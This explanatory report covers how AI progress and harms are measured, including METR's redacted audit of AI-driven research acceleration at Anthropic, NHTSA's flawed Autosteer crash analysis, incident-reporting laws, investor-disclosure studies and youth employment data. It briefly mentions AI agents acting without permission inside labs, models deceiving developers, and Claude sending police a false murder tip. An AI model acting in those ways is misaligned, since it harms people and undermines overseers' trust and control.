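A single benchmark can't track AI for long, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, created by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Anthropic has its own version, known as AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a technical summary, explains that both use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In its textbook form:

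chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(ability − difficulty)))

The constant *s* describes how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. If *s* is 1, a model whose ability is two units above a test's difficulty will get 88 per cent of the answers right. Two more units of ability raise its score only to 98 per cent. On a test two units harder, the same improvement would raise the score from 50 to 88 per cent. The index can therefore show progress that an easy test would hide, as long as some models have taken both tests, which connects them.

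Analysts then plot each model's score against its date and fit two straight lines, one before a chosen date and one after it. The acceleration is the ratio of the slopes:

acceleration = points gained per year after the break ÷ points gained per year before it

The result can depend heavily on where the analyst puts the break. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives Anthropic's own figures from April 2026. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times) with the break at the release of Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 points (about 4.3 times) with the break at Opus 4.6. The larger increase comes mostly from one very strong new model.

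METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers the statistical uncertainty in one analysis. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and the lower end would mean hardly any acceleration. Anthropic's tests are also becoming too easy again. Epoch AI warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean some of its apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so combining the companies' scores could hide some of the acceleration.

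### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Faster progress after October 2025 doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in computing power for training. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI explains 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times as fast (1 + 0.2 × 0.9). AI would therefore be multiplying the rate by about 1.6.

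In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests another cause. Progress across the industry had already sped up once, when companies began training models to reason through problems at length. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts that acceleration at 90 per cent and dates it to April 2024. According to nostalgebraist, it came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025, so it may simply have benefited later from the same training methods. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, and nobody credited them with it.

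METR accepts that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks AI has since become the main one. The public can't judge this claim because METR's reasons for it are redacted, as Cotra notes. Continued fast progress doesn't settle the question, since OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. Future scores might help, because if AI is the main cause, progress should keep accelerating as the models get better at research. A single change in training methods would more likely produce one lasting increase in speed.

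### Why twelve times can mean twice

Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive, a much larger gain than METR's estimate. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the staff's figure describes a person's work, while METR's describes the improvement of the models, which also depends on computing power.

Cotra gives two reasons for the difference. First, models improve through both better methods and more computing power for training, so if AI speeds up only the search for better methods, overall progress speeds up by less. Second, that search needs both researchers and computers to run their experiments. In a simple model where researchers and experiments matter equally, making researchers nine times as fast makes the search only three times as fast, the square root of nine.

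If better methods and greater computing power contributed equally to past progress, the two steps combine into:

overall speed-up = (√personal speed-up + 1) ÷ 2

| Personal speed-up | Search for better methods | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 24 times | 4.9 times | 2.9 times |

Better methods also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ideas, so staff would need an ever larger speed-up to keep progress at the new rate. Cotra roughly estimates that each person would now have to work about ten times faster to double the rate of progress.

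The closeness of ten to twelve, which Cotra finds striking, is weak support for the staff's estimates. In the table's simple model, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would fit any personal speed-up from 4 to about 21 times, so staff could be overestimating their gains by a factor of three and still be within the range that fits. Cotra's ten also means doing everything ten times as fast, including thinking and talking to colleagues. Staff may have had in mind only the tasks AI helps with most, or work they would not have done without it.

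Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to work out what this implies for research. If engineers once spent half their time coding, and every project still needed the same mix of code and other work, even instant coding could at most double their output. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that they are using more code for each piece of research, perhaps because they can now try more ideas. Some of those ideas will be useful, but the amount of code doesn't show how many.

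### Experts who expected less

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Both expectations look too low compared with METR's central estimate, although Greenblatt's range is still possible under some of METR's alternative analyses.

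These experts had good reason to be sceptical of self-reports. In late 2025 Anthropic's heaviest users of AI reported a median gain of about two times and a mean of more than three. In a discussion quoted in *wunan's Shortform*, one critic suspected that the numbers were inflated, and another cited METR's first trial as evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them. But that trial tested tools from early 2025, and finding that people exaggerate an effect doesn't show that the effect is small.

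Outsiders also had less evidence. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, in an otherwise steady pace. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that interpretation harder to defend. But nostalgebraist thinks the change in Anthropic's pace was already visible in public scores, so missing data may explain only part of the surprise.

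### Anthropic's response

Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about METR's findings. It had said in a filing to investors earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version, thought Anthropic had already met that threshold.

Anthropic's policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so the company could declare the threshold met without accepting METR's measurement of what had already happened.

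### Access on the company's terms

METR's audits of Anthropic drew on material the company had not published, so they uncovered things the public could not have found. METR learned that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, an error the company was expected to correct, and that Anthropic's private estimate was much closer to two than its public wording implied. METR could also include unreleased models in its measurements.

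Anthropic controlled what METR could publish, and the terms changed during the year.

| | Review of the February report | Study published in November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR used | The report, a private supplement and written answers | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's control | It could redact passages or veto publication | It could redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

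METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence METR could not describe, including estimates of progress in research methods and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the material it removed was confidential and might help its competitors move faster.

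That reason is plausible, since details of how a company improves its models would help competitors, and publishing them could speed up the whole industry. But outsiders would need the same details to check whether AI caused the acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published figures. It may be stronger, but METR also says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure about it.

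Redactions seem to have mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger of AI agents acting without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions that METR noted, the four companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

A company can also stop an auditor from examining something, which doesn't leave a visible gap the way a redaction does. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact.

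METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions. During this period, one member of its team also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosing these pressures helps readers judge the report, but an auditor that depends on companies inviting it has an incentive to avoid displeasing them, even if none of them pays it.

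Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence. Members of Congress could read the redacted passages without publishing them, and could ask another auditor to repeat METR's analysis. The inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon system gained similar powers to compel evidence in 2021, but only years after the prosecutions.

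## Government records of deployed AI

Governments can order companies to hand over records about their products, and their statistical offices survey whole economies. Cars that do part of the driving have been on public roads for more than a decade, so American road safety officials have unusually long experience of examining AI products, but one of their best-known findings about these cars came from a miscalculation.

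### A 40 per cent fall in crashes

In May 2016 a driver in Florida died in a crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, investigated. In January 2017 it reported that the crash rate had dropped by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of the package that steers. Electrek gives the rates as 1.3 crashes per million miles before installation and 0.8 after. Both rates count only crashes that set off an airbag.

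The Los Angeles Times' *An agency hid Tesla crash data for nearly two years* (2019) reports that the statistician R. A. Whitfield thought the result too remarkable to accept without evidence. NHTSA had not published the number of crashes or miles behind the rates. Whitfield's firm asked for these numbers in February 2017, and the agency refused because it thought disclosure could harm Tesla's competitive position. The firm sued, and the government released the data in November 2018.

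### How missing miles create an effect

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. If the records include every crash but only some of the miles, the rate will be too high:

apparent crash rate = true crash rate ÷ share of miles recorded

Suppose a fleet has 10 crashes in the 10 million miles before it gets a new feature, and 10 in the 10 million miles after. The feature has made no difference. But if the records contain only 6 million of the earlier miles, the crash rate before installation will appear to be 1.67 per million miles instead of 1, and the feature will seem to have cut crashes by 40 per cent.

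Whitfield's firm, Quality Control Systems Corp., found this problem in the Tesla data in its re-analysis, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

| Mileage records | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Gap around the time of installation | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
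| No reading before installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Treated as sold with Autosteer | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

The bottom row gives NHTSA's result, a fall from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles. But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes involved cars for which the agency had counted no earlier miles.

For the 8,881 cars with a gap, Tesla had supplied one mileage reading from before Autosteer was installed and another from after. NHTSA left out the miles driven between the two readings because nobody knew when in that period the installation had happened. The omitted miles came to about 59 million, more than twice the pre-installation miles NHTSA counted. The crash rate in this group rose by about 60 per cent after installation if all the omitted miles were driven before it, but fell by 77 per cent if they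 were all driven after it.

Relatively few missing miles could have produced the whole effect. The two overall rates would have been equal if the data had included another 41 million miles before installation, with the later mileage unchanged.

Among the cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59 per cent after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is weak evidence that Autosteer caused crashes. The group made up only 13 per cent of the cars, and Quality Control Systems Corp. could not vouch for the data. The study could not include cars wrecked before Autosteer became available, which would make the earlier period look safer than it was. The later rate also covers all driving, whether or not Autosteer was switched on.

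By May 2018 NHTSA was calling its analysis of Autopilot "cursory". It could have made a better comparison by asking Tesla for data on the same models without Autopilot. Insurance records offered another check, and in them the Highway Loss Data Institute found 13 per cent fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in claims for injuries or damage to other people's property.

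### What crash reports contain now

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes. The current rules, in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They cover driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises, and automated systems that can do all the driving, at least in some conditions.

A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash was serious enough.

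| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag going off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Within 5 days |
| Only less serious property damage | No report | By the 15th of the next month, with some exceptions |

Under the 30-second rule, a company cannot leave out a crash on the grounds that the driver grabbed the wheel just before it. The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash, even if it hears from a news story or lawsuit it has not verified. Late or false reports can bring fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

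Companies don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so no one can calculate even a flawed version of the 2017 rate from the crash reports. Several organisations asked for more information when the rules came up for renewal. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA refused to add mileage because it would change the purpose of the reports and make them more work. It described them as an early warning of defects, not a way to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can still ask for mileage when it investigates a particular system.

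Collecting reports of individual crashes is a sensible way to find defects. A single report of a car driving into a parked fire engine may justify an investigation, however many miles the fleet has covered. But the same report is almost useless for deciding whether the fleet is safer than human drivers.

### Using compliance records as a score

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often treat records collected for monitoring as though they measured performance. Even accurate records can fail to support comparisons of performance. For example, a company that reports 20 crashes over 40 million miles has four times as many crashes as one that reports five over 5 million miles, but half as many per mile.

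Mileage alone doesn't make a comparison fair, because one company may drive on quiet suburban roads and another in a crowded city centre. A company whose cars transmit detailed data will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them. California used to publish how often test drivers took over from automated cars, and Lin and colleagues note that companies chose their own routes and vehicles for those tests. The state's vehicle department warned that the reports were not meant for comparing companies.

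Company claims about safety can have the same problems. In a letter published in June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticised Tesla's claims for its Full Self-Driving system, which a driver must supervise (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Citing a Reuters investigation, they wrote that Tesla had compared its crashes in which an airbag deployed with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. If every airbag crash required a tow, but only 40 in 100 towed crashes involved an airbag deployment, Tesla would appear to have 60 per cent fewer crashes than an equally safe fleet.

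The senators also objected that Tesla compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, and counted a crash only if the system had been on within the five seconds before it. Because of these problems, Tesla's figures can't establish how much safer the system is than a human driver, though the problems don't show that it is more dangerous. NHTSA's crash reports don't contain the mileage needed to check Tesla's figures.

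Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared its cars' crashes over 7.14 million miles with estimates for human drivers. Lin and colleagues regard this as stronger evidence than raw crash counts, although Waymo was evaluating its own cars. The distance is also far too short to compare deaths. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before chance became an unlikely explanation for the lack of deaths.

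Lin and colleagues want anyone making such a comparison to state in advance what ability they are judging, under what conditions, how they measure use, and whom they are comparing against. Their argument includes no new measurements, but the Autosteer episode supports it. Under this rule, NHTSA would have had to say how it counted miles, which might have revealed the gaps before the announcement.

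NHTSA may eventually collect more suitable evidence. It plans to turn the crash-reporting order into a permanent regulation, and the Office of Management and Budget lists a separate proposal to identify measures for tracking the safety of automated vehicles.

### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act extends monitoring to many other uses of AI. It classifies some systems as high-risk, including many that employers use to select job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. Article 72 requires the companies that provide these systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform for as long as they are in use. This post-market monitoring could help close the evaluation gap between tests and real use.

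Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. DLA Piper (2025) lists what counts as serious: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies have complained that several of these terms are vague. Providers must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and two days for some other cases.

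These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. Because the duties to monitor and report cover only high-risk systems, they will probably have little practical effect before those dates, even if their own starting date has not formally changed.

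The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, Article 55 requires them to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

An incident report depends on somebody noticing that the AI system may have caused the harm, which is also why most drug reactions go unreported. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 5 per cent of qualified men and 15 per cent of qualified women. No applicant can detect this from one rejection. Somebody has to compare many applicants and find out which were qualified. Article 72 could produce that comparison, but the applicants' records are usually held by the employer rather than the provider. Even the employer rarely learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

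### State laws and the White House accord

The United States has no equivalent national duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A similar New York law, with a 72-hour limit, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

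California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, some thefts of a model, losses of control that injure or kill people, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would probably not qualify. The state could therefore receive no reports in a year when many people suffered smaller harms.

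Some outside checks are due sooner. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose auditors before they know those standards. An audit of internal controls would mainly show whether a company follows its procedures, not whether its products help or harm people. The FAA found that compliance doesn't guarantee safety after it treated the 737 MAX's compliance with regulations as a sign that the plane was safe.

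Several research groups want the federal government to set up a database of AI incidents, like those for aviation accidents and faulty medical devices. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes one proposal, from the non-profit Future Society. Until such a database exists, researchers depend on volunteers and on news reports, which tend to cover large companies and dramatic failures.

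### Four incidents in 307

Companies that sell shares to the American public must tell investors, in public filings, about risks and events that could matter to them, and can face legal penalties for misleading them. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether known AI failures appeared in these filings. They matched 307 of 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports, to 21 listed companies. They then searched each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident.

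| Most specific thing in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about the same technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general warnings were often only loosely relevant. In 84 of the 278 cases, the filings mentioned both the kind of technology and the kind of harm involved. In the other 194, they mentioned only one of the two.

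The search seems to have been thorough. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed and found nothing they had missed. Four companies account for 238 of the 307 incidents, but the result hardly changed when they left out the largest contributors.

Companies did not necessarily break the law in the other cases. They have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's false statement about one person may be trivial to a company as large as Alphabet, Google's owner. Most of the incidents that did appear had cost money or led to legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported a loss of about $304 million, and General Motors reported $478 million in connection with Cruise, its driverless-car business.

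Companies disclosed two of 42 severe incidents and four of 215 limited ones, counting legal consequences. With so few disclosures, chance could easily hide a real tendency to disclose the more harmful incidents more often.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, matched 1,901 incidents to company filings. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7 per cent), which is close to Chincholikar and Chawla's result. The study also found that the filings covered about half of the incidents, which appears to conflict with that result, but it counted an incident as covered if the company had named that type of risk, even in general terms.

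The larger study found that filings named the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In one case from November 2024, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, but Alphabet's filings before and after contained no matching risk.

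Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether this could be chance by shuffling the types of risk among each company's incidents within the same year. By chance, companies would have warned in advance of 29 per cent of the harms to society, but they had warned of 1 per cent. The researchers think companies mainly disclose harms that could cost them money, but could not observe those costs directly.

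Filings now cover more types of risk. The share of incidents whose risk type had never appeared in filings fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. Companies may be more aware of the risks, or they may be listing everything to protect themselves. After American regulators issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to warn of attacks regardless of their own exposure, and the warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would be attacked.

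Both studies leave out most private companies. OpenAI alone is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

### Computers and electric motors

Government statistics cover people and companies that no incident report mentions, but they rarely identify AI as the cause of a change. Economists had the same trouble with computers. In 1987, Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

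Paul David offered an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric power stations had opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Many early adopters replaced a steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. Electric motors did not supply half of factory power until the early 1920s, and manufacturing productivity grew much faster in that decade.

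American productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, and economists credited computers with much of the increase. Growth slowed again about ten years later, so computers did not bring a lasting acceleration. David's comparison explains why a useful technology may take decades to affect the statistics, but a useless one would also have no effect on them in the meantime. To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence from organisations that have already changed how they work.

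Early gains are also hard to detect in productivity statistics. If AI made 5 per cent of a country's work 20 per cent more productive, output would rise by about 1 per cent. Spread over four years, that would add about a quarter of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which often varies by more than a point for other reasons. Time savings like those reported in the UK's Copilot trials raise measured output only if people use the time to produce something that the statistics cover.

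### Young workers in three countries

Employment figures might show an effect sooner, because employers can stop hiring before they reorganise. Studies from 2026 seem to conflict. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford University, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of workers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November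 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The countries may really differ, but part of the conflict could come from what the researchers measured. Hiring changes much faster than the number of people employed. Suppose an occupation has 10,000 workers and normally hires 300 young people a year on permanent contracts. If that falls by a fifth, to 240, the occupation will have 60 fewer workers after a year than it otherwise would, or 0.6 per cent. Researchers measuring hiring could correctly report a 20 per cent fall, while others measuring employment could correctly report no visible change. Employers might also replace permanent contracts with temporary ones, which would reduce permanent hiring without reducing employment.

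The choice of comparison matters too. Suppose youth hiring falls by 30 per cent in exposed jobs and by 20 per cent in other jobs. A researcher who compares the two will find hiring in exposed jobs 12.5 per cent lower than if both had fallen equally (70 ÷ 80 = 0.875). Another will point out that most of the fall also occurred in other jobs, and so probably had some other cause. The first researcher's estimate is the effect of AI only if hiring in both kinds of job would have changed by the same proportion without AI. That is doubtful after 2022, when interest rates rose and technology companies, whose jobs are among the most exposed, cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

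A gap between exposed and other jobs can also overstate how many people have lost work. For example, if ten young people who would have become programmers become nurses instead, the gap widens even though none of them has lost work.

| | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| With AI | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Employment in exposed jobs is now 18 per cent lower than in other jobs (90 ÷ 110), but nobody is out of work. The Stanford gap could partly reflect the same kind of shift. It could also understate job losses, if AI indirectly reduced employment in the comparison jobs too.

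Researchers usually estimate an occupation's exposure to AI from the tasks AI could perform, which may differ from what employers use it for. Two employers with the same mix of jobs have the same exposure, even if only one has bought AI software. Statistical agencies could improve on this by asking employers when they adopted AI and what for, and linking the answers to payroll records. Early adopters would still differ from other employers, but researchers could at least see whether hiring changed before or after adoption.

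Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. David's factories fit this argument well. The comparison may exaggerate the delay, because a company can give AI to all its staff without replacing a building, and AI agents can do some of the reorganising. But a hospital or a bank would still have to decide who checks the work and who is liable for mistakes.

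If Kapoor and colleagues are right, companies with the same AI tools should get very different results depending on how much they have changed the way they work. If the models' ability matters more, results should improve soon after a better model arrives, even in companies that have changed little else. Records of individual companies could distinguish between these possibilities, which national averages can't do.
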